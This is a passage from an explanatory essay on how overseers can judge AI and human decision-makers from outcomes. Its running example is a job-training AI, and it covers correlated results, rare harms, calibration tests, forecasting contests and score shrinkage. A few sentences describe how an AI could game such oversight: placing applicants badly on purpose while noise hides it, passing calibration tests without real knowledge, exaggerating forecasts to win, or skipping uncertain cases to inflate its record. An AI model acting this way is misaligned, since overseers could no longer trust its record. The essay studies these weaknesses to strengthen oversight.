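independent ones. Parshakov (2026), in *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs*, estimates ρ for professional matches of the video game Counter-Strike. The team that wins a round earns money for better weapons in the next, so a lucky early win can lead to others. With a correlation of about 0.074, 15 rounds are worth only 7.35 independent ones.

As the number of trials N grows, the effective number of independent trials approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between trials. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a correlation of 0.1, at which 100 trials and 1,000 trials are each worth about ten independent ones.

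Much smaller correlations matter when there are thousands of applicants. If local conditions typically move a town's placement rate about 5 points up or down, the correlation between two applicants in the same town is about 0.01. Suppose each town has 100 applicants and uses only one of the policies. Each group of 100 is then worth about 50 independent applicants, and the overseer needs about 18,600 applicants for each policy instead of 9,300. If the trial used just two towns, one for each policy, no number of applicants would be enough, because neither town's results could ever be worth more than 100 independent ones. (Running both policies in every town would let much of the local luck cancel.)

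An overseer can estimate ρ from ordinary results. Parshakov divides the actual variance of the scores by the variance they would have if every round were independent, which gives an estimate of 1 + (N − 1)ρ. In the job-training example, if placement rates in towns of 100 applicants had twice the variance that independent luck would produce, ρ would be about 0.01. The calculation has to adjust for real differences in strength between teams, or in qualifications between towns, which would otherwise look like shared luck. It also can't detect a cause that affects the whole sample. If all the results were collected during the same recession, comparing towns won't show how much the recession affected them.

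An AI can itself create such a shared cause by sending thousands of similar people to the same course, whereas a hundred caseworkers with different hunches would spread their applicants over many courses.

Forecasting benchmarks have the same problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical set of questions about US politics in 2025, asked in 2023, when the presidential election looked like an even bet. A forecaster could pick a winner and answer all the questions as if that candidate were certain to win. Half the time this would produce an excellent score, because so many of the answers depend on the election result.

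Counting results instead of questions can also make a test look larger than it is. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) evaluates forecasts on 400 questions that produced 791 results. Half of the questions concern data series such as share prices, and most of these were checked at about three dates. A share that is above its starting price after 30 days is more likely to be above it after 90. If the correlation between results at different dates were 0.5, three results from one question would provide as much information as 1.5 independent results.

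### Results that arrive too late

Suppose an agency assigns 5,000 applicants a year, half of them by each policy, and records who is in work a year later. It would need almost four years to assign enough people and another year to learn the last results. Adding towns could shorten the assignment period, but not the year's wait for the last results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes a similar delay in forecasting, where scoring predictions of a distant event such as a US election can take years.

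Researchers often avoid waiting for outcomes by backtesting, or asking a model about events that have already happened but that it should not know about. However, the questions can leak their answers. Paleka and colleagues found that this happened in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Since the dataset contained only questions whose answers were known by early 2024, the answer had to be yes. Backtesting also helps less with decisions than with forecasts, because an archive can show who won an election but not how an applicant would have done on a different course.

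The AI may have been replaced by the time the results arrive. In April 2026, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov listed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 among the models they planned to test. By October, *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) had reported results for GPT-5.6 models. An agency that ran a five-year trial would learn which of two old systems had been better, but it could use the results to judge a successor only by assuming that the new model makes similar decisions.

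Old results can mislead even if the model stays the same, because the tasks change. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* found that, on a coding benchmark, the error in predicting a model's score for the next month more than doubled when the past scores used were 12 months old instead of one month old. Job markets change too, so an overseer who waits for more results ends up relying on older ones.

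### Rare disasters

Averages are of little use for harms that almost never happen. Suppose the job-training AI occasionally sends someone to a fraudulent provider that leaves them deep in debt. If this happens with probability p and each case is independent, the chance of seeing no such case in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

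**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n**

After 1,000 decisions without a disaster, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, which would mean 300 disasters among 100,000 applicants. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, puts the number of failure-free trials needed at 29 to bound the rate below 10%, 299 to bound it below 1%, and 2,995 to bound it below 0.1%.

With too few trials, a rare failure can seem never to happen. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment on how AI models respond when a software tool occasionally fails. At the three lowest failure rates, from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 10,000, the researchers ran 90 batches of up to 50 trials, and the tool never failed. The formula predicts no failures in about 88 of those 90 batches, so the researchers learned almost nothing about how the models would respond to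 one.

A clean record should reassure an overseer less when the harm would be rare anyway. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers safety tests in which people try to make a model produce harmful output. If an overseer initially thinks that harm rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, a clean test of 520 prompts lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability falls only to about 44%. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

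Shared causes make a clean record even less reassuring. If fraudulent providers appear mainly during recessions, a thousand clean decisions in a good year are weak evidence about a bad one. Shared causes can also make safeguards fail together. Suppose a human reviewer and an automatic check each miss 1% of bad assignments. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1 in 10,000. *R-BED* uses a bound that does not assume independence, under which both could miss as many as 1 in 100. This could happen if they rely on the same list of approved providers.

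### The numbers for different tasks

When the two groups are about equally noisy, the sample-size formula simplifies to a rule of thumb:

**results needed for each decision-maker ≈ 16 × (noise / gap)²**

Venture capitalists rarely have enough results to show which of them make better decisions. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) compares investors' portfolios with random selections from the same years and groups of companies, and finds that even the best portfolios do no better than expected by chance. According to the study, this is not definitive evidence that individual investors lack skill. Skill would be hard to detect in any case. If one investor's companies succeeded 15% of the time and another's 10%, it would take about 680 investments by each to tell them apart.

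The gaps and noise levels below are illustrative, and all the numbers assume independent results, 5% significance and 80% power.

| Task and comparison | Gap | Noise in one result | Results needed for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional policy: unemployment half a point lower | 0.5 points | 2 points | 250 regions |
| Start-up investing: 15% or 10% of companies succeed | 5 points | 33 points | 680 |
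| Hiring: 80% or 75% of recruits stay for a year | 5 points | 42 points | 1,100 |
| Negotiation: prices 1% better on average | 1% | 10% | 1,600 |
| Lending: 4% or 5% of borrowers default | 1 point | 21 points | 6,700 |
| Job training: 62% or 60% find work | 2 points | 49 points | 9,300 |
| Rare disasters: 1 or 2 in 1,000 decisions | 0.1 points | 3.9 points | 23,500 |

The regional policy comparison requires the fewest results, but each one is a whole region's unemployment rate, so it would take 500 regions in all.

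## What can outcomes not show, however many are collected?

With enough results, an overseer can tell whether one job-training policy gets more people into work than another. But no number of results will show a particular applicant's chance of finding work, or how that applicant would have done on a different course.

### One person, one result

A single result can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Suppose the AI gives an applicant called Dana a 70% chance of finding work after the welding course. If she finds work, her true chance may have been only 40%. If she doesn't, 70% may still have been right, because three in ten people with that chance fail to find work. Noise can also hide deliberately poor decisions, since an applicant whom the AI placed badly on purpose looks just like an unlucky one.

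The overseer could look at how other people like Dana did, but would have to decide who counts as similar. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) discuss it in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. Dana may be over 50, have a school certificate and live in a town whose factory has just closed, and each of these traits defines a group with its own success rate. If the overseer includes only people who match her in every recorded detail, the group may contain nobody else.

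Roth and colleagues call individual probabilities "fundamentally unknowable". They describe two worlds with indistinguishable weather records. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked the rainy days at random before time began, so each day's chance is either 0% or 100%. Nobody can see which days God picked, so the best available forecast is 50% in both worlds.

### Calibration and the base rate

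An overseer can at least check whether the AI is calibrated, but a forecaster who always states the base rate (here 62%) passes that check. A forecaster can also fail it and still be useful. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives the example of a place where it rains every second day. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain before each dry day and 90% before each wet one is not calibrated, but is far more useful than a calibrated forecaster who always says 50%.

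The Brier score does reflect this difference, and the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate it from calibration. The method puts equal forecasts into the same group. Let group k contain N_k of the N forecasts, let q_k be the probability stated for that group, and let f_k be the share of its events that happened. If f is the share of all the events that happened, then

**average Brier score = f(1 − f) − (1/N) Σ N_k(f_k − f)² + (1/N) Σ N_k(q_k − f_k)²**

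The three terms are called uncertainty, resolution and reliability. MacKay proves the formula by expanding the squares, but it also follows from the earlier split for a single event, which gives each group an average score of f_k(1 − f_k) + (q_k − f_k)². Averaged over the groups, the first part equals the uncertainty, f(1 − f), minus the resolution, which is the variance of the groups' success rates. The second part averages to the reliability.

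Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is, so the forecaster can't change it. Resolution is higher when the forecaster sorts people into groups with very different results. Reliability measures calibration error, so despite its name a lower value is better. The table applies the formula to a large number of applicants, half of whom have an 82% chance of work and half a 42% chance:

| Forecasts | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
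|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% for everyone | 0.2356 | 0 | 0 | 0.2356 |
| 82% for the stronger half, 42% for the weaker | 0.2356 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.1956 |
| 92% for the stronger half, 32% for the weaker | 0.2356 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.2056 |
| 82% or 42%, chosen at random | 0.2356 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2756 |

The overconfident forecaster who says 92% and 32% still beats the base rate. The overseer could also correct those forecasts by reading 92% as 82% and 32% as 42%. No correction would help the forecaster who says 62% for everyone, because those forecasts contain no information about who is stronger. This is why Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, recommend testing expertise by the Brier score instead of the calibration score.

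Calibration is still useful to people who act on forecasts. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that calibration error, measured in a decision-maker's own gains and losses, equals what that person loses by acting on the forecasts instead of on the frequencies that followed them. If 82% of the applicants with an 82% forecast find work, an agency that planned for 82% loses nothing from calibration error. It might still have done much better with more informative forecasts.

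Murphy's formula works only if forecasts repeat. If the AI gives every applicant a slightly different probability, each group contains one person and has a success rate of 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty for any forecaster, including one who guesses. Overseers can avoid this by rounding the forecasts, say to the nearest 10%. But even with perfect data on large groups, they can't tell how much of the remaining 0.1956 is due to chance. Everyone in the stronger half may have an 82% chance, or some may be certain to find work while others have a much lower chance.

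### Passing a test without knowledge

A forecaster can become nearly calibrated without knowing even the base rate. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who sees only past forecasts and results, and knows nothing about what produces the results, can get as close to calibrated as desired in the long run. This holds for any sequence of results, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the forecaster's method.

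The proof only works if the forecaster can randomise and the opponent has to choose each result before seeing the forecast. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains why. An opponent who saw the forecast first could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast would be at least 50 points off. If the forecaster instead picks at random between, say, 30% and 60%, the opponent has to choose the weather without knowing which forecast it will be.

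Foster and Vohra's survey presents the argument as a game between the forecaster and an opponent called Nature. If Nature had to reveal its strategy first, including any probabilities it uses to randomise, the forecaster could calculate the chance of rain each day, round it slightly and announce it. These forecasts would be close to calibrated. The minimax theorem, a standard result about two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, implies that the forecaster can do equally well on average without seeing Nature's strategy. Some randomised forecasting method therefore works against every sequence.

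Stricter calibration tests don't solve the problem. If the weather always alternates between two wet days and two dry ones, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated over all days, odd days and even days. Checking only the days that follow two dry ones would reveal the flaw, because those days are always wet. But Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that an uninformed forecaster can eventually pass every such check that a computer program could carry out. According to the survey, this guarantees only that the forecasts will look consistent with past results, and they may not predict future ones.

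*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended the result beyond calibration. It covers any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of results and gives a forecaster who states the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Someone who knows the test but nothing about the process can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the outcomes. In principle, keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of possible tests.

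These theorems show that such strategies exist, but not that a trained AI will find one. They also assume that the forecaster sees each result before making the next forecast, whereas an AI assigning training places may wait a year for a result. Still, they show that passing a test based only on forecasts and results doesn't prove that the AI knows anything about the applicants.

### Ways around the theorems

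The impossibility disappears if the overseer can drop one of the assumptions, and the most practical way to do that is to compare forecasters. The survey describes a test by Feinberg and Stewart that uses occasions when one forecaster says, for example, 70% and another says 40%. They can't both be right, and enough such occasions will show that at least one is wrong. The test can identify a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, but if neither knows them, both can still pass. Similarly, Brier scores show which of two AIs forecasts better, but not whether either has found the true probabilities.

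Another solution is to rule out some processes in advance. Al-Najjar and colleagues assume that a forecaster can learn the process from data and will eventually have little left to learn. In their test, the forecaster names a date by which she will be able to predict long-run frequencies precisely, and an uninformed forecaster can't reliably pass. But the overseer has to know beforehand that the assumption holds, and it is hard to justify for a job market.

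Limits on computing power also help tests catch uninformed forecasters. Fortnow and Vohra designed a fast test that treats parts of the sequence of results as a number followed by its factors, and fails any forecaster who didn't expect the correct factors. An uninformed forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which is probably infeasible for ordinary computers. The survey concludes that people should be sceptical when a very complicated forecaster passes a simple test. That warning applies to an overseer who checks a large AI model with a few statistical tests.

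Some tests can screen out uninformed forecasters without these restrictions, but they aren't practical. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs one that rarely fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and that nobody can pass by strategic guessing. The test has no fixed deadline for a verdict, and it requires the forecaster's whole method, including the forecasts it would have given after events that never happened.

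Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, which they revised in December 2026, take a different approach. They define an expert as someone who can acquire information, and use a contract to put off people who can't. Suppose an event has either a 75% or a 25% chance of happening, and an expert can pay 5 for a pilot study that points to the likelier outcome three times out of four. The contract pays 45, asks the adviser to name the less likely outcome, and charges a penalty of 100 if that outcome occurs:

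| Adviser | Chance of penalty | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Expert who runs the study | 37.5% | 45 − 37.5 − 5 = 2.5 |
| Non-expert who thinks both outcomes equally likely | 50% | 45 − 50 = −5 |
| Non-expert who feels sure the event has a 75% chance | 25%, in the adviser's view | 45 − 25 = 20 |

The expert accepts the contract and the undecided non-expert declines it, but the overconfident non-expert also accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract acceptable to every expert will fail to deter non-experts who hold certain beliefs. Their scheme also depends on the adviser caring about the money.

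### What a limited overseer can check

Since nobody can verify the true probabilities, an overseer needs a more modest standard. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, propose one based on whether the overseer can tell real results from simulated ones. For each applicant, a computer draws a made-up result using the AI's stated probability, so that someone with a 62% forecast "finds work" 62% of the time. The overseer then receives a file with either the real result or the made-up one, and runs a test on it that answers yes or no. The AI's forecasts are outcome indistinguishable if, for every test in a stated collection,

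**|Pr(yes on a real record) − Pr(yes on a simulated record)| ≤ ε**

where ε is a small tolerance.

An overseer who has only the files, in which all the applicants look alike, can't tell real results from those simulated using the AI's forecast of 62% for everyone. An overseer who has also read the interview transcripts can use a test that accepts a record if a stronger applicant found work or a weaker one didn't. This test accepts 70% of the real records but only 50% of the simulated ones, so the forecasts fail it for any ε below 0.2.

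Under this definition, whether a forecast is adequate depends on the overseer's computing power as well as their information. Dwork and colleagues imagine a world in which half of all people are certain to succeed and half are certain to fail, but no feasible calculation can tell them apart. A forecast of 50% for everyone passes every test the overseer could run. An overseer with more computing power might find the pattern, and the same forecasts would then fail its tests.

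The overseer's access to the AI matters too. Dwork and colleagues describe a medical board that audits a program's forecasts of five-year survival with one of four levels of access:

| The board sees | What the program has to achieve |
|---|---|
| Patients' files and results only | Correct average forecasts in every subgroup the board can test |
| The program's forecast for each patient as well | Calibration within every such subgroup, known as multicalibration |
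| The program's answers about any patient the board invents | No known pattern distinguishes the results, even using those answers |
| The program's code | The same, even using the code |

A program can meet either of the first two standards without being much more complex than the board's tests. For the last two, Dwork and colleagues prove under plausible assumptions that no polynomial in the tests' complexity and 1/ε bounds the program's complexity. Being able to query the program therefore gives auditors more power. The researchers take this as scientific support for letting auditors query the risk-assessment programs that courts use, rather than giving them only a list of past forecasts.

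### When two models disagree

Two multicalibrated models can both fit the data on many groups and still give Dana very different chances. If one gives her 80% and the other 45%, her own result won't show which is right. Roth and colleagues show that if the models disagree about many people, the overseer can use the disagreement to improve at least one of them.

Suppose two models' forecasts differ by more than 10 points for 20% of applicants. The overseer splits these applicants into two groups by which model gives them the higher chance of success. At least one group must contain at least 10% of all applicants. In that group, the models' average forecasts are more than 10 points apart, so at least one average must be more than 5 points from the true success rate. The overseer can measure this error with enough results, because it is an average over a large group.

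The overseer then shifts the wrong model's forecasts for the group up or down until their average is correct. This lowers the model's expected Brier score by the group's share of applicants times the squared error, here at least 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.00025. If the models still disagree about many people, the overseer repeats the process. A Brier score can't fall below 0, so two models that each start at 0.2 would need at most 1,600 corrections to almost agree. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complicated the models are, which makes the method attractive for checking large AI systems.

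Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure guarantees only that the models will agree, not that they will be right. Each correction makes a model more accurate, but the process stops once the models agree. Two models that both predict 62% for everyone agree from the start, so the procedure would never separate the stronger half from the weaker half. AIs trained on the same incomplete records could easily miss the same kind of difference.

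Another objection is that the models still disagree about 1% of people, and their agreement about everyone else doesn't help Kasey, who is in that 1%. Roth and colleagues reply that these cases are few enough for an institution to treat specially, for example by referring them to a panel of experts or using whichever forecast is more favourable to the person. That seems reasonable for Kasey, but it doesn't help people about whom both models are wrong in the same way.

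### Two results for the same case

A forecaster may give a coin a 50% chance of heads because they know it is fair, or because they think it could be biased either way. In the first case the uncertainty is aleatoric, and in the second it is partly epistemic. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) shows that one toss per coin can't distinguish these cases, but two independent tosses of each coin can. The two tosses match half the time if all the coins are fair, and more often if the coins are biased.

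The same would be true of applicants if each of them could live through the year twice, with independent luck. Suppose that 62% of a large group find work. The table gives three possible explanations:

| Applicants' true chances | Find work the first time | Find work both times | Excess over 0.62² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% for everyone | 62% | 38.4% | 0 |
| 82% for half, 42% for half | 62% | 42.4% | 0.04 |
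| 100% for 62% of them, 0% for the rest | 62% | 62% | 0.2356 |

With one result per applicant, the three groups look identical. The excess in the last column is the variance of the applicants' true chances, the part of the uncertainty that better information could remove. In the second group it is 0.04, which is also how much reading the transcripts improves the Brier score.

Johnson and colleagues use this idea to train models on pairs of independent answers to the same question, giving the model the first answer before it predicts the second. The first answer doesn't improve the second prediction if the model already predicts the right probabilities. In the second group above, a calibrated model that has only the base rate would raise its forecast from 62% to about 68.5% after being shown that an applicant found work once. Multiplying that increase by 0.62 gives 0.04 again, so the overseer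 can use the change in forecast to measure how much information the model lacks.

They tested the method on images that more than 50 people had each labelled. The task was to predict how the labels for each image would be divided. Their best model estimated its own squared error at 0.054, and the actual error was 0.052. A more common method, which measures how much eight separately trained networks disagree, estimated 0.014 when the actual error was 0.053. The networks tended to make the same mistakes, so the disagreement between them understated the error.

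*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a model trained on only one result per case can learn the total uncertainty, but can't divide it into aleatoric and epistemic parts without further assumptions.

*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test that needs only one result per case. Many models report a range of probabilities for each person, and a wide range is supposed to mean that the model has little information. A model passes the test, and Hoarau calls it epistemically calibrated, if the share of successes among people given the same range equals the average of that range. The test would catch a model whose forecasts were too high whenever its ranges were wide. But Hoarau also proves that if a model passes, the width of the range gives no information about the result beyond what the average gives. A model with calibrated forecasts and random widths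 would therefore pass too, so the test can't show that the widths are right.

Dana can't take the welding course twice from the same starting point. If she takes it again next year, she will be older and more experienced, and her first result will have changed her prospects. The overseer could pair her with someone whose file is identical, but that person may differ from her in ways the file doesn't record. If the overseer pairs such applicants at random, the excess is zero in all three groups in the table, because one person's result is unrelated to the other's hidden advantages.

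### The option that nobody tried

To judge a decision, an overseer also has to know how the alternatives would have turned out. The AI sends Dana to the welding course, so nobody learns how she would have done in nursing. If it sends everyone like her to welding and 62% find work, its forecasts may be perfectly calibrated, but the records would be the same whether the nursing course would have got 50% or 75% of them into work.

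Decisions often determine which outcomes anyone sees, which computer scientists call the selective labels problem. A lender learns whether borrowers repay but not whether rejected applicants would have. Suppose a loan officer meets many applicants with identical files and approves the half who interview well. Of these, 90% repay, while only 70% of the others would have. An AI that learns from the records will forecast 90% for everyone with that file, although the true average is 80%. If the AI approves them all, their repayment rate will eventually reveal the mistake, but if it is too pessimistic about some group and rejects everyone in it, there will be no repayment records to correct the forecast.

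*Defining Expertise* (2024) proves that if a decision-maker's choices never vary among people with the same recorded information, some of those people never get one of the options. It measures expertise by how closely choices follow the results each person would have under each option, and shows that the more expert the decision-maker is, the less the choices can vary among people with the same recorded information. Less variation makes it harder to learn from the records how the alternatives would have done.

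The overseer can create the missing variation by choosing the course at random for a small share of applicants. If the AI's choices are better than random ones, these applicants will do worse on average, and the group has to be large enough to reveal the difference. Randomising also shows only average effects. Suppose a randomised trial establishes beyond doubt that one policy gets 62% of applicants into work and the other 60%. The better policy might help 2% of applicants and harm nobody, or it might help 40% who would have failed under the other policy and harm 38% who would have succeeded. Each applicant goes through only one of the policies, so a larger trial would not show which is true.

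## Does choosing the top scorer select skill or luck?

An overseer choosing among several AI systems will usually pick the one with the best record. This selects for luck as well as skill, and luck matters more when there are many systems. Suppose 20 systems each assign 400 applicants to training programmes. In the long run, one of them gets 62% of its applicants into work, and the other 19 get 60%. The better system will have the best record only about 18% of the time. The best record will typically have a placement rate of nearly 65%, although no system's long-run rate is above 62%.

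### The tournament paradox

In a forecasting contest, the most accurate contestant can have almost no chance of winning. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated a contest with 300 forecasters and 100 yes-or-no questions, roughly the number in real tournaments. The events had true probabilities of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, with ten events at each level. Each contestant had a fixed error size, spread evenly across contestants from 0 to 30 percentage points. On each question, chance decided whether the contestant's forecast was too high or too low by that amount. The contestant with the lowest total squared error against the actual outcomes won.

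In the simulation, the contest's winner was most often around the 100th most accurate of the 300 forecasters, and the few most accurate never won. This happened even though the more accurate of two forecasters usually beats the other.

MacKay's example of events with a true probability of 50% shows why. Over 100 of them, a perfect forecaster scores exactly 25 in total. A contestant who is always off by σ, in a random direction, has an expected score of 25 + 100σ², and luck moves that score by a standard deviation of 10σ. If the contestant's luck is z standard deviations better than average, the score is

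**25 + 100σ² − 10zσ**

This is lowest when σ = z/20. In a field of 300, the luckiest contestants are about two to three standard deviations luckier than average, so the winner's typical error will be around 10 to 15 points. If errors range evenly from 0 to 30 points, contestants with errors of that size rank between 100th and 150th in accuracy. The most accurate contestants all make nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score, so they can't compete with this group. If twenty contestants say 40% or 60% at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will beat the perfect forecaster.

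According to the formula, the paradox should disappear once everyone's error is above about 15 points, because a larger error then hurts a contestant more than good luck is likely to help. When Aldous raised the range of errors to between 15 and 45 points, the most accurate contestants had the best chance of winning, though the very best won less often than he had expected. The same pattern held for finishing in the top ten.

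The result depends on how contestants err. If they all overestimate every probability, the most accurate one has a relatively good chance of winning. If half overestimate and half underestimate, one of the best is likely to win when events happen about as often as their true probabilities imply. Otherwise, a biased contestant may win. Aldous considers it a more serious problem that his contestants err independently. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so fewer of them have a lucky combination of errors. AI systems built on the same few language models probably share even more errors.

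Placement rates don't produce this paradox, because a good policy's rate depends on luck about as much as a poor one's. Of the 20 job-training systems, the good one has an 18% chance of having the best record, compared with about 4% for each of the others.

### Contests reward exaggeration

The simulated contestants all report their honest forecasts. A prize for first place gives real contestants a reason to misreport theirs, even under a proper scoring rule, because they want to beat everyone else rather than get the best expected score.

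*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event and two forecasters. The first believes the event's probability is 80%, and the second believes it is 90%. If both report their beliefs, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. This quadruples her estimated chance of winning, even though it worsens her expected Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.18.

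Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) showed in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward 0% or 100%. This can make a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident. An overseer who knows about the incentive can adjust for it, but one who treats contest entries as the forecaster's actual beliefs may reject a good forecaster.

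Some contestants do this deliberately. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a US college basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. Witkowski and colleagues recount that he modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. An AI's forecasts can become distorted in the same way, even if the AI doesn't want to win, when its developer keeps whichever version comes top most often.

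Asking more questions reduces the benefit of exaggeration in some contests. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) simulated a forecaster who knew the true probabilities and competed against 30 others. With five questions, this forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when answering honestly and 17.3% of the time when distorting two answers. Distorting a single answer helped much less in contests with more than about ten questions.

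It is tempting to conclude that honesty always wins in the long run. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, prove that it does not for a forecaster who is far ahead. Suppose a forecaster knows that each of 100 events has a 70% chance, and her only rival knows nothing and always says 50%. The rival's total score is 25 whatever happens. If k events happen, her possible scores are:

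| Her forecast | Total score | Events needed to win | Expected score | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (honest) | 49 − 0.4k | more than 60 | 21 | about 98% |
| 60% (hedged) | 36 − 0.2k | more than 55 | 22 | about 99.9% |

Hedging worsens her expected score but makes her lead safer. In the contest that Monroe and colleagues analyse, moving her forecast halfway toward those of her uninformed rivals gives her a better chance of winning than a nearly honest forecast, however many questions there are. The gain becomes tiny as the contest gets longer, so a forecaster who cares even slightly about accuracy might not hedge.

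When two contestants are about equally good and neither can predict the other's forecasts well, roughly honest forecasts give each the best chance of winning. This is because her chance of winning rises almost in proportion to her score. Honesty may stop being the best strategy over many questions, because the better forecaster will pull clearly ahead. With three or more contestants, each has to beat the best of the others, which brings back the incentive to exaggerate. Monroe and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that the best forecaster will usually win if there are enough questions. A long contest might therefore identify a good forecaster even if the forecasts it collects are misleading.

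A lottery can restore the incentive to be honest. Witkowski and colleagues prove that honesty can be strictly the best strategy in a contest only if the winner is chosen partly by chance. In their lottery for two forecasters, each one's chance of winning is 50% plus half the amount by which her Brier score beats the other's. The forecaster who believes 80% then has a 50.5% chance if she is honest and 49.4% if she says 95%. But with odds this close to even, a single lottery is a poor way to find the better forecaster. Holding a lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries identifies the better forecaster more reliably as the number of questions grows. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that they know of no significant competition that has adopted such a method.

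When a leaderboard lets contestants choose their questions, they can also improve their scores by avoiding uncertain ones. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip every event with a probability between 20% and 80%, because forecasting it would worsen her average in expectation, even if she knew the exact probability. An AI allowed to skip the most uncertain applicants could improve its record in the same way.

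### When a very high score is a warning

Taking risks makes results more variable, so some risk-takers will do extremely well. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu argued in 2012 that extreme success can therefore be a sign of risk-taking rather than skill.

Suppose an agency is comparing 100 job-training systems. Ninety are careful and spread applicants over many courses. They place 62% of applicants on average, and luck moves their results by about 2.4 percentage points. The other ten are risky and send everyone to a single course. They place 60% on average, but luck moves their results by about 10 points because those results depend on one industry. About 97% of the systems that place between 62% and 66% will be careful ones, while about 98% of those that place more than 70% will be risky ones. The agency would therefore do better to choose a system that placed between 62% and 66% than one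 that placed more than 70%.

Repeated selection can make this worse. In a simple model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), the average skill of those who survive selection may rise at first but eventually falls, even though skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

An overseer can look for risky systems by checking how much their results vary between towns and years. A system that places 75% in one town and 45% in the next is a poor choice even if its average is slightly higher than the others'.

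### Shrinking scores toward the average

Even if every system's score is an unbiased estimate of its ability, the top scorer's score is too high on average, because the overseer picked that system partly for its luck. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The usual correction is to shrink each score toward the average, and by more when the scores are noisier.

Suppose the systems' true placement rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which is a variance of 4. Each system has made 400 decisions with a success rate near 60%. The variance due to luck is then 0.6 × 0.4 / 400 = 0.0006, or 6 in squared percentage points. Reliability is the share of the variance in the records that comes from real differences:

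**reliability = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of luck) = 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.4**

If skill and luck both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of a system's true lead over the average is its recorded lead multiplied by the reliability. At a reliability of 0.4, an overseer who sees a lead of 6 points should estimate a true lead of 2.4 points, with a typical error of about 1.5 points.

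We would expect the best record among 20 such systems to lead by about 6 points. In this example, 40% of that lead is skill and 60% is luck. Choosing the top scorer is still worthwhile, because it gains the agency about 2.4 points on average over choosing at random. An overseer who could see the true rates would gain about 3.7 points.

The overseer can't observe the variance of skill, but can estimate it from the records. If the variance of the records is 10 and luck accounts for 6, differences in skill account for the other 4. With only 20 systems, this estimate is rough.

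Shrinking all the scores by the same factor doesn't change their order, so it can't undo the tournament paradox. Shrinkage can change the order when some records are longer than others. A system that leads by 4 points after 4,000 decisions has a reliability of 0.87 and an estimated true lead of 3.5 points, so it is a better choice than the one that leads by 6 points after 400 decisions.

The correction also has to account for how much luck affects each system. If luck moves a risky system's results by 10 points, the reliability of its score is only about 0.04, and a 10-point lead shrinks to 0.4 points. The formula can be too harsh if a few systems really are far better than the rest, because it assumes skill follows a bell curve, which makes such large differences almost impossible.

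### Scoring forecasters against their best peers

Shrinking a noisy score makes it less misleading but doesn't remove the noise. Srinivasan and colleagues try to remove some of it with a method called WOMAC ("Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd"), which compares forecasts with an estimate of the true probability instead of the actual outcome.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 5%, a forecaster says 6%, and the event happens. Her Brier score for that question is 0.88, although her forecast was excellent. If her most accurate peers said 4% on average, WOMAC would give her a score of 0.0004 instead. To score a forecaster on one question, the method works as follows:

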